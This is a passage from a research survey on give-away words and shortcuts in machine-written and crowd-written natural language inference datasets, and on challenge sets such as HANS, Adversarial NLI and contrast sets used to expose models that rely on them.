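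| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | Humans (95%, 128) | tall (85%, 418) | sleeping (84%, 1,747) |
| Llama-2 | person (81%, 22,264) | Someone (100%, 4,092) | celebrity (92%, 2,359) |
| Mistral | There (99%, 16,707) | be (97%, 5,154) | The (81%, 38,491) |
| GPT-4 | person (85%, 11,764) | to (85%, 7,087) | swimming (92%, 16,281) |

The percentages are similar for people and models, but the counts are much higher for models. Each set has 44,543 contradictions. "Sleeping", the crowd workers' favourite, occurs in about 3% of the contradictions in SNLI, while "swimming" occurs in about a third of those in GPT-4's data. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's data, and "sitting on a bench" occurs more than 10,000 times in Mistral's. In the significance test of Gardner and colleagues, "swimming" has a *z* of about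 159, compared with 45 for "sleeping".

Crowd workers share many of the habits behind these words. The models generalised to write entailments ("person", "activity", "outdoors") and added a purpose or a relationship to write neutral hypotheses ("trying", "friends", "team"). Román Jaimes lists "going to" and "practicing for" among the word pairs that predict neutral in SNLI. In Llama-2's data, 95% of hypotheses containing "going" are neutral, as are 87% of those containing "practicing" in GPT-4's data.

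These figures describe raw output, because Proebsting and Poliak deliberately did no filtering and used a single prompt. They note that small changes to a prompt can change the output a lot. They also leave open how much these give-aways harm a model trained on both sentences.

### Gender stereotypes

The same study looked for gender stereotypes by ranking the words that occur in hypotheses with "woman", "man" and similar words. It ranked them by pointwise mutual information, this time between two words instead of a word and a label, and excluded words already in the premise.

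In GPT-4's hypotheses, the top words for "woman" include "bikini", "oven" and "baking", and those for "man" include "suit", "mowing" and "beard". Mistral's data link "woman" with "cradling" and "baby", and "men" with "boxing" and "fighting". SNLI has a similar pattern, with "mascara" and "knitting" for women and "wrestling" and "poker" for men. There are a few exceptions, such as "scientist", which is among the top words in both Llama-2's and Mistral's entailments when the premise mentions a woman. For race and age, Proebsting and Poliak found no clear stereotypes, possibly because the models mention race much less often than SNLI's workers did.

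All four sets use captions from SNLI, so some of these associations may come from the photographs. A caption about a woman in a kitchen suggests "baking" even if it doesn't contain the word. The ranking also includes pairs of words that occur together only three times. The study therefore shows that machine-written data contain the stereotypes, but not that the models make them stronger.

Some of the associations could also work as give-aways. For premises about women, the words most associated with GPT-4's contradictions include "suits", "men", "meeting" and "business". Changing the gender of the people in a caption is another quick way to make it false.

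### WANLI: imitating hard examples

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write examples but didn't rely on it to understand the task. They started from MNLI and worked in four stages.

They first trained a RoBERTa model on MNLI for five epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded the probability it gave to each pair's correct label after every epoch. They call a pair ambiguous if this probability varies a lot between epochs. Their 98,176 seeds were the most ambiguous quarter of the pairs for each label, leaving out the telephone conversations. For each seed, they found the four MNLI pairs with the same label and the most similar internal representations in RoBERTa. They read these groups and found that the pairs in each tended to need the same kind of reasoning, even if their topics differed.

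GPT-3 then received each group of five pairs as a prompt and wrote five new ones in the same pattern. One seed pair gave a 5% chance that a part is free of defects and a 95% chance that it has one. From that group, GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied." This stage produced 372,404 pairs.

The third stage was a filter. It removed 79,278 pairs in which the premise and hypothesis were identical, which is about a fifth of everything GPT-3 had written, and another 4,732 that copied an example from the prompt. Liu and colleagues then wanted to keep the most ambiguous of the remaining pairs. But a new pair has no label yet and wasn't in RoBERTa's training data, so they couldn't measure its ambiguity in the usual way. They defined a substitute, the estimated max variability:

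σ(x) = max over labels *y* of SD over epochs *e* of p_e(y | x)

Here *x* is the new pair, p_e(y | x) is the probability that the RoBERTa saved after epoch *e* gives to label *y*, and SD is the standard deviation. As an invented example, suppose the five saved models give "neutral" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. Their standard deviation is 0.23, and if no other label varies more, that is the pair's score. A pair on which all five models are 98% sure of the same label scores close to zero. Because the score is the maximum over the labels, it can be computed without knowing the correct one. The score is only a moderately accurate substitute for the real variability, with a correlation of 0.53 on 3,928 MNLI pairs that Liu and colleagues held out to test it.

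They kept the highest-scoring half, with equal numbers for each label GPT-3 had been imitating. Finally, crowd workers reviewed 118,724 of these pairs, two workers to a pair. Each worker chose a label and could revise the text or reject the pair. If the two chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one at random. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, only 3.5% of which contain a human revision. GPT-3's text cost $678, while the reviews, at 12 cents each, cost about $28,500. Skipping human review therefore saves a lot of money, which helps explain why many later projects have done so.

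### Fewer old give-aways, and some new ones

Liu and colleagues trained fastText, the bag-of-words program that Gururangan and colleagues had used, on WANLI's hypotheses alone. They first balanced the three labels, so guessing would score 33.3%. The classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an MNLI sample of the same size, so its advantage over guessing was about half as large on WANLI.

The filter probably explains part of this difference. If a give-away from MNLI reveals a pair's label, a model trained on MNLI will tend to predict that label confidently from early in training onwards, so the filter gives the pair a low score and discards it. But the filter can't detect a give-away that is new in GPT-3's writing. This fits Liu and colleagues' plot of the words that correlate with labels. "Not" and "no" still predict a label in WANLI, but most of the other correlated words differ from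 MNLI's and, like "second" and "was", have no obvious connection to any label. Liu and colleagues suggest that these correlations come from GPT-3's prompts, which used a different linking word and different examples for each label.

WANLI's premises also contain clues to the label, unlike MNLI's. Each MNLI premise comes with one hypothesis for every label, so the premise alone can't predict the label. For WANLI, GPT-3 wrote a new premise for each pair, and a classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9%, slightly more than the one that saw only the hypotheses.

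The labels are also uneven. Only 15% of the pairs are contradictions, although the filter kept equal numbers for the three intended labels. Reviewers must have given a different label to a large share of the pairs that GPT-3 wrote in imitation of contradictions. Liu and colleagues think GPT-3 imitates contradictions poorly because it was trained on mostly coherent text, where one sentence rarely contradicts the one before it, but they didn't test this. A model that always answers "neutral" is right on 48% of the pairs.

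They also checked place names, since earlier work had found too many Western ones in generated biographies. The United States accounts for 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI, compared with 26% in MNLI.

Nobody knows which of the four stages matters most, because comparing versions of the method would have meant collecting and labelling a new dataset each time, which Liu and colleagues couldn't afford. In early trials, human reviewers who revised freely often simplified the pairs and put familiar artefacts back in, so the final dataset keeps a revision only when both reviewers made one. Despite WANLI's new give-aways, models trained on it did better than those trained on MNLI on every outside test in the study.

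### GNLI: hypothesis and label from a tuned model

Hosseini and colleagues wanted their dataset, GNLI, to vary in subject and style. They showed 18 short texts from eight domains, such as news headlines and shopping reviews, to a version of PaLM 2 and had it name a new domain and write a text for it. The results leaned heavily towards certain kinds of internet forum, so the researchers looked through about 1,000 results, picked 38 domains by hand, and had the model write equal numbers of short and paragraph-length premises for each.

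A second model, the 540-billion-parameter FLAN-PaLM, wrote the hypotheses. Hosseini and colleagues adapted it to the task by prompt-tuning on MNLI. This method leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains only a short series of vectors, here 100, placed before the input. They chose it partly because a model with so few trainable parameters can't memorise the training set. They had also tried prompting the model without any training, but the examples it generated were poor.

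The tuned model reads a premise, writes a hypothesis and then writes the label. The crowd workers whose hypotheses it learned from were given the label first. Unlike them, the model is never told to write something false.

Three of the researchers checked 500 examples. At least two of them agreed on a label for 490, and the generated label matched theirs on 80% of these. It matched on 90% of the 344 examples where all three agreed.

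The paper by Hosseini and colleagues reports no hypothesis-only score and no count of words by label. Its appendices cover only the sample texts for the prompt and the training settings. The paper describes the hypotheses as creative, but one of its examples is a plain negation. For a Reddit title about learning the difference between "literally" and "figuratively", the contradiction is that the writer "did not bother learning" it. One example is weak evidence about 684,929 pairs, and outsiders can't run these checks because the team didn't release the data.

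Models trained on GNLI did well on the TRUE collection, but GNLI may still have give-aways. A model can learn enough from a dataset with many give-aways to outperform other models.

### Audits of newer generators

All the generators described so far are old. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 in November 2021, and Proebsting and Poliak used a GPT-4 version from June 2023. Much stronger models have appeared since, but their NLI data has been checked less thoroughly.

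Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, had Google's Gemini-Pro write 40,000 pairs about implied meaning. To avoid putting more negation in the contradictions than in the other hypotheses, they had Gemini-Pro start from a hypothesis that the premise implied and change a few words to make the others. A final step paraphrased most of the hypotheses. In their example, a woman complains about a noisy neighbour, and the implied hypothesis is that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable for disruptive behaviour. The neutral version replaces the behaviour with parking violations. The contradiction says such neighbours "should not be punished", so it still contains negation, at least before the paraphrasing.

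Havaldar and colleagues conclude that there are few artefacts because their hypothesis-only accuracy is similar to that of other benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since the usual benchmarks include SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier gets about 70%.

*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset built around particular grammatical constructions. The researchers read 100 examples and found the labels accurate but often trivial. Some entailments repeated the premise almost word for word, and contradictions often replaced one word with its opposite. A hypothesis-only classifier could miss both patterns, and a model trained on such pairs might well learn the lexical overlap heuristic.

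OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the most recent generator in these studies, wrote the pairs for *SEA-NLI*. A trial run of 2,400 pairs again contained frequent words that went with particular labels, so a much newer model still produced give-aways when it had no rules against them. The researchers then banned those words and added a list of rules to the prompt. For example, a contradiction couldn't just add "not", a neutral hypothesis couldn't use "might" or "possibly", and the three hypotheses for a premise couldn't differ by more than four words in length. The published word-frequency plots don't allow a comparison between the strength of the trial run's give-aways and that of GPT-4's "swimming".

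*SEA-NLI* also reports that, even with the new rules, only 492 of 23,712 pairs (2%) passed the first round of filtering. A pair passed only if both a bag-of-words classifier and a DeBERTa model trained for NLI misclassified it. The other 98% did not necessarily contain shortcuts, since DeBERTa may have classified many of them correctly by comparing the sentences, as an NLI model should. The filter also favours pairs with wrong labels, because a model's correct answer to such a pair counts as an error. Human reviewers later changed 9% of the labels.

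No study here trains a hypothesis-only classifier on raw NLI data from a 2026 model and reports the score, as Proebsting and Poliak did for GPT-4. The closest substitute is *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026), which covers other tasks. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares had models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families write training data for sentiment, emotion and grammar tasks, then measured how quickly and reliably an encoder learned each example. Most of the generated sentiment and emotion sets were easier to learn than human data. Give-aways could explain this, but so could a lack of borderline cases, and the study doesn't separate the two.

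### Why the give-aways arise

There are four plausible causes, and the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

Some give-away words seem to be copied from the prompt, most clearly in Mistral's data. The sample entailment in the SNLI instructions begins with "There are", and the sample contradiction is "The pets are sitting on a couch." About 37% of Mistral's entailments contain a capitalised "There", and about 70% of its contradictions contain a capitalised "The". "Sitting" and "couch" also predict contradiction. Proebsting and Poliak point out that language models often copy features of the examples in a prompt. They also count Llama-2's "Someone" as a copied word, but the prompt only has "Some puppies", so that case is weaker. "Couch" also predicts contradiction in SNLI, whose workers had read the same example, though the word is much rarer there. Replacing the prompt's example about dogs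 with a different one would be an easy test of this explanation, but the study used only one prompt.

The phrase "swimming in a pool" isn't in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it from there. But the instructions explain that the sample contradiction works because dogs can't run and sit at the same time, which encourages the model to name an activity that rules out the one in the premise. Few photo captions describe someone swimming in a pool, so the phrase contradicts almost any caption. It is a good answer for a single premise, and all of GPT-4's contradictions were correct in the label check, but it becomes a problem when the model repeats it for thousands of premises.

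Weaker generators seem to use cruder methods. GPT-3 often repeated the premise. When Hosseini and colleagues tried a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, many of its entailments were pieces of the premise and many of its contradictions were simple negations. "Not" occurs in roughly 17% of Mistral's contradictions, while GPT-4's ten most frequent give-aways for contradiction include no negation. A stronger model may therefore replace negation with other give-aways rather than leave none. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in much more than size and Hosseini and colleagues give no counts.

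Some researchers write prompts that rule out stock phrases, such as one about a swimming pool. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) has the generator pick two sentences from the premise at random and write a hypothesis that contradicts one and mentions something related to the other without contradicting it.

**Low diversity in sampling.** A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the sampling settings decide how closely its choices follow those probabilities. Some settings can turn a mild preference into a dominant one. Proebsting and Poliak used a temperature of 0.75, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.75 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gave "swimming" a probability of 30% and 70 other words 1% each (invented numbers), this temperature would raise the share of "swimming" to 57%. They also used a top-p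 of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely words needed to reach 90% of the total probability. This would raise the share further, to 63%. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but a much stricter top-p of 0.5.

Prompting the model separately for each premise makes the repetition worse. SNLI's FAQ advised workers not to reuse the same sentence, but GPT-4 could not have followed that advice because it had no record of its earlier answers. Each generated set also came from a single model, while SNLI had many writers with different habits.

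None of these studies tested whether changing the sampling settings changes the number of give-aways. Lago and colleagues confirm that repetition remains a problem with newer models. To match the size of the human dataset after removing near-duplicates, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data. They also compared four kinds of prompt, including one that showed the model ambiguous examples and asked for more like them. The kind of prompt had no consistent effect on how hard the data were to learn. This is a reason to suspect that WANLI's filter and human reviewers matter more than its use of examples to imitate, although WANLI chose its examples more carefully and concerns a different task.

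**Imitation of an existing dataset.** A generator that learns from MNLI's hypotheses may learn the crowd workers' habits along with the task. "Not" and "no" were give-aways in MNLI and remained give-aways in WANLI, which fits this explanation. The SNLI-trained classifier's score of 88% on GPT-4's data also fits, but its cause is hard to isolate because GPT-4 had the same instructions and premises as SNLI's workers and may also have seen SNLI during its training. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to examine that last possibility with models whose training data are public, but those models couldn't write accurate entailments.

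The risk is probably greatest when the generator is tuned directly on the old dataset, as in GNLI and in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* GNLI's labels are split almost evenly (35% entailment, 34% neutral and 31% contradiction), which Hosseini and colleagues attribute to the even split in MNLI. If tuning can pass on label proportions that closely, it could also pass on the wording that goes with each label.

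## Test sets built so that a shortcut fails

Researchers test whether a trained model depends on a shortcut by giving it pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They generate these pairs from templates, pay people to look for pairs the model gets wrong, or make small edits to existing test pairs. A model can pass or fail any of these tests for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

### HANS and its three heuristics

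McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for the lexical overlap heuristic and two special cases of it. A model using the subsequence heuristic predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. A model using the constituent heuristic does so whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

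| Heuristic | It gives the right answer | It gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

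HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic works and five where it fails. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V". A program fills the slots with two nouns, a preposition and a verb to produce pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. In half of them, the premise entails the hypothesis.

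The small vocabulary is chosen so that nearly any noun can sensibly be the subject or object of any verb. A model therefore can't reject a hypothesis just because it's absurd, as it could with "The book read the student." When a template depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the template needs.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a hypothesis that isn't entailed is neutral or a contradiction. For example, the premise might be "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Both could be true, which suggests neutral. But readers usually take the premise to mean that the help went only one way, which suggests contradiction. A model trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels, and its neutral and contradiction predictions both count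 as non-entailment.

### Why the two halves need separate scores

Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that always follows the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment for all 30,000 pairs. It gets the 15,000 entailed pairs right and the 15,000 non-entailed pairs wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

Tossing a coin also gives 50% overall, as does never predicting entailment. A model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random gets 33% on the entailed half and 67% on the other, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment, and this averages 50% too. Distinguishing these four models requires a separate score for each half.

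BERT, the best of the four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its HANS scores were very uneven:

| Heuristic | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six separate scores show that the model almost always predicts entailment. From their average of 55% alone, it would seem to be guessing, with results slightly above chance.

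If a model simply predicts entailment less often, it gains about as much on one half as it loses on the other, so the sum of the two scores in each row stays near 100%. A sum well above 100% means that the model can tell the two kinds of pair apart. BERT's sums are 111%, 103% and 114%, so it could do this slightly. It did a little better with lists such as "the doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", where it got 39% of the non-entailed pairs and 77% of the entailed ones right. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, it got none right.

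### What a HANS score shows

A score near zero on the non-entailed half is strong evidence of a heuristic, because sentences that merely confused the model would cause errors on both halves. Mechanical Turk workers did make errors on both, scoring 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others. McCoy and colleagues had already excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. The sentences are hard, but their difficulty doesn't explain BERT's uneven scores on the two halves.

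A model that fails HANS may still know some grammar. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to find a sentence's subject. They suspect that training on MNLI did too little to teach it to use this knowledge for inference. MNLI has 1,274 pairs that support the subsequence heuristic and only 72 that contradict it.

A high HANS score is weaker evidence than a low one, and it means little if the model has trained on similar sentences. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training set, BERT's scores rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS. They then repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT had originally classified every entailed passive correctly, but when the only passives in the added pairs were non-entailed, it scored 0% on the entailed ones. It had apparently learned another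 shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. When they left out the non-entailed passives instead, it scored 0% on those.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained a BERT model on MNLI and found that it still relied on lexical overlap. Reducing their models' reliance on shortcuts raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points.

There is less evidence about larger models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion parameters. The models did poorly on HANS with no solved examples in the prompt and much better with a few. The paper gives only overall accuracy, and only as a graph. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens never rose above chance on HANS. We can't tell from its overall accuracy whether it was guessing or following the heuristic, because both would score at chance.

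### Adversarial NLI

HANS covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to find a model's weaknesses for themselves.

A worker receives a short passage and a label, and tries to write a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. The worker gets up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds, and after each one sees the probability the model gave to each label. If the model gets a pair wrong, the worker suggests why, and two other people check the label. If those two disagree, a third person checks it too, and Nie and colleagues discard the pair if there is still no agreement. Workers earn a bonus for each confirmed error.

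After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new pairs and the older data, then used it as the next adversary.

| Round | Adversary | Source of passages | Confirmed model errors, share of attempts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 1,000 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 1,000 |
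| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on all of this and round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to articles | 8.6% | 1,200 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted into NLI pairs. In round 3, the error rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%, so the adversaries did become harder to fool.

The training set includes failed attempts to trick the model, but the test set contains only confirmed errors, which is why the test scores are so low. In round 1, BERT gave the label the writer intended about 70% of the time, yet it scores 0% on that round's test set.

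### Whether the score depends on the adversary

One objection to such a test is that a model's score depends on how much it resembles the adversary as well as on how good it is. The original scores, in percent, support this objection. The labels are balanced, so guessing gives 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
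| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |

The adversary was BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. With the same training data, RoBERTa scores 48 points higher than BERT on round 1 but lower on rounds 2 and 3. XLNet, a model of the same generation that was never an adversary, scores lower than RoBERTa on SNLI and round 1 but higher on rounds 2 and 3.

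Nie and colleagues have two replies. First, they drew each adversary in rounds 2 and 3 at random from a group of models, and other models also do poorly on the resulting pairs. BERT scores below chance on them, so the workers must have found weaknesses that such models share. Second, the method works with any adversary, and future rounds could use a more varied group.

The first reply is convincing for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which are closely related. It is less convincing for a modern generative model, which may make quite different mistakes. For such a model, ANLI is just a collection of difficult pairs, and the model's score isn't comparable with the score of a model that the pairs were chosen to fool.

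Researchers can also filter a dataset instead of paying people to write examples that a model gets wrong. *SEA-NLI* measures how filtering affects a shortcut based on word overlap. The shortcut predicts entailment for the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction for the middle group and neutral for those with the least. Its F1 score is 57% on the unfiltered pairs and 40% on the hard subset left after filtering. Unlike HANS, which makes this shortcut fail every time, the filter only weakens it.

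### Whether the pairs need outside knowledge

Another objection is that a model can fail ANLI because it doesn't know some fact, even if it uses no shortcut. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist spend several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development pairs by the kinds of reasoning behind their labels. In rounds 1, 2 and 3, respectively, 58%, 63% and 64% of the pairs involved reasoning beyond their text.

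Some labels depend on the date. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis, that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, is labeled entailment, which was correct in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date and subtracts correctly will be marked wrong.

These percentages overstate the problem. NLI labels have always assumed common knowledge. About half of the tagged pairs are also neutral, and the tag may only mean that the hypothesis is plausible. In one such pair, the premise describes an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist, and the hypothesis says the brother was a novelist and a politician. To answer correctly, a reader only has to notice that the premise never calls the brother a politician, which requires no knowledge of India. The model predicted entailment, perhaps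 because the word "politician" appears in the premise.

Epoch AI's *Adversarial NLI*, a benchmark description from a research organisation, treats world knowledge as part of what the test is meant to measure. That is reasonable for a general test of language understanding, but it makes shortcuts harder to find, because a wrong answer could come from a missing fact instead of a shortcut. A bad label could also be the cause, though a linguist disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels.

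### Passing Adversarial NLI without the premise

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. With all the training data, this hypothesis-only model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. The full model scored 24 points higher in round 1 but only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher in rounds 2 and 3.

They considered two explanations, that the test pairs are extremely hard or that the training data are poor. To rule out the second, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MNLI. It scored about 86%, as good as BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, so they concluded that the test pairs are very hard. That may be right, but a fine-tuned model can still score about 43% on round 3 without the premise. For models trained on ANLI, this is a fairer baseline than the 33% expected from guessing.

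Models may also gain a little from learning individual writers' habits. Some workers contributed only to the test set. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the whole test set but 49.7% on these workers' pairs, and BERT's score dropped by 5 points. The versions trained only on SNLI and MNLI did no worse on these pairs, so the gap appears only after training on ANLI, as one would expect if the models had picked up some of its writers' habits. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible.

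Later models score higher on ANLI, but published results are still far from solving it. GPT-3 was barely above chance in 2020. None of the six models Madaan and colleagues tested, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, passed 70% on round 3. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models. The best, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, got a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on the three labels) of 60.0 on round 3 with no solved examples in the prompt and 66.8 with 24.

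*Pushing the Boundary on Natural Language Inference* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step before choosing a label. The 32-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier results on 7 of 11 adversarial test sets.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Developers of large models seldom report NLI scores, and Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3's was the only major release to include any. The published results are therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest current models could score.

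Adding more ordinary training data doesn't seem to help much on ANLI. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that 600,000 extra pairs from MNLI and FEVER raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. It also reports that giving the classifier graphs of the statements the sentences make, instead of the original wording, lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI. ANLI's labels seem to depend much more than SNLI's on details that the graphs lose.

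### Contrast sets and edited pairs

A contrast set consists of existing test pairs with small edits, usually ones that change the correct label. Gardner and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for sets edited by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had asked people to make similar edits to NLI pairs in 2019, and called the results counterfactually augmented data.

The edit leaves most of the pair unchanged, including many of the clues a shortcut could use. A rule such as "negation means contradiction" gives the same answer before and after any edit that doesn't affect the negation. If the edit changes the correct label, the rule must be wrong on at least one version.

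Editing the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger do, exposes any model that ignores it. If the hypothesis is edited instead, such a model can still get both versions right, because the new wording may contain a new clue to the label. This risk is greater when a language model does the editing.

In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit hypotheses from SNLI's test set. Lin took 500 pairs with each label and asked for two new versions of each pair, one for each of the other labels. This gave 3,000 pairs covering all six possible label changes. Lin prompted the model to make the smallest edit that would produce the new label and, when turning an entailment into a contradiction, to make the contradiction obvious.

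One premise in Lin's examples says that four people and a baby are crossing a street, while the hypothesis says "fewer than four people and a baby". The correct label is contradiction, but an ELECTRA-small model trained on SNLI predicted neutral. The model scored 89.0% on SNLI's test set, 83.2% on the contrast set and 85.0% on a second contrast set generated later. (It reached 90.6% on the first set after training on those same 3,000 pairs, which says little about robustness.)

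Lin attributes the drop from 89.0% to 83.2% to artefacts, but mislabelled pairs could also explain part of it. Lin checked a tenth of the set by hand and was satisfied with the quality, but gives no error rate. If, hypothetically, 5% of the labels were wrong, those errors alone would account for most of the drop.

Some edits also seem far from minimal. In one example, the premise is about two children running past a dinosaur in the woods, and the hypothesis is about a zoo's dinosaur exhibit and its new animatronic figure. An NLI model could label the pair neutral just because the two sentences share so little.

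The contrast set could also be too easy. Gemini had to make contradictions obvious, and it may have used the same few words each time, as GPT-4 did with "swimming". A model could then pass by learning those words, or because its training data had already taught it the same pattern. Lin reports no hypothesis-only score, which would have been a simple check.

*From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025) used a program to generate 14,363 contrast pairs from SNLI with grammatical rules. Another ELECTRA-small model scored 89.8% on SNLI and 74.9% on these pairs. This 15-point drop is more than twice the one Lin found with the same type of model and original dataset, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how the contrast set was made.

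Petrov read 20 of the errors and attributed about a third of them to word overlap. The sample is very small, and some of the labels are doubtful. In the paper's opening example, the premise is that friends are hiking up a rocky mountain trail, the hypothesis is that they are on a forest trail, and the label is contradiction. A mountain trail can run through a forest, so neutral seems a better label, although the model's answer, entailment, is wrong either way.

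### Stress tests and FLUKE

Stress tests change many test pairs in one fixed way, usually without changing the label. One test in a set that Naik and colleagues published in 2018 adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses. This reduces the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise without changing the hypothesis's meaning. Other tests in the set involve spelling errors, antonyms, numbers, negation and length.

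Nie and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER but not on ANLI. It scored about 91% on ordinary MNLI pairs, 86% on pairs with spelling errors, about 67% on the word-overlap test and 62% on the negation test. The drop on the word-overlap test shows that an irrelevant change affects the model, but not necessarily that the model relies on overlap, since an odd phrase at the end of a sentence may itself be confusing. A model can also pass the test by learning to ignore that phrase, which would not help with other kinds of overlap.

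*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of edits, most of them more natural. GPT-4o makes 17 kinds of change to existing test examples, from typos and passives to negation and Singaporean English. For classification tasks, people then check that each edited example is fluent and relabel it, because some edits change the correct label.

None of FLUKE's six tasks is NLI. The closest is detecting contradictions in dialogue. On that task, general-purpose language models were less sensitive to the edits than small fine-tuned models such as BERT, but the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were about as sensitive as the small models. Across tasks, negation was often the most disruptive edit. It changed whether GPT-5's answer was correct for 7% of school mathematics problems and 23% of instruction-following prompts.

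FLUKE's main score is the percentage of examples for which the edit changes whether the model's answer is correct. An edit that turns a wrong answer into a right one also counts as instability, because the wording still affected the result. The score has to be read with accuracy, since a model that gets every example wrong both before and after the edit would look perfectly robust.

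## How accuracy outside the training domain is compared

Researchers test a model more broadly than a challenge set allows by using data that other people collected in a different way, where the habits of the training set's writers shouldn't help it. The procedure is simple, but some of the choices it involves can change which model or training set scores best.

Hosseini and colleagues followed the usual steps in their study of GNLI. They fine-tuned T5 models on each of four training sets (MNLI, Adversarial NLI, WANLI and GNLI) and chose the training settings on validation data. They then tested the models on datasets that none of the models had trained on, converted the labels to a common scheme and averaged each model's scores across the test sets. Because the training sets range from 102,000 to 671,000 examples, the researchers also cut GNLI to the size of MNLI, which made little difference.

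Papers differ on what makes a test set out-of-domain. Liu and colleagues count a test set as out-of-domain if its makers worked independently of MNLI and WANLI. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, define a domain by the source of its documents. They compared five ways of generating training data for models that check summaries, using 100,000 examples from each. All the examples came from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the out-of-domain test used BBC articles from the XSum dataset. With the larger of the two T5 models they trained, only their own method, TrueTeacher, did better on the BBC articles than a baseline without synthetic data. But the models that wrote TrueTeacher's summaries had learned to summarise from XSum, so the style of the test summaries probably wasn't new, even though the articles were.

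### Kinds of test set

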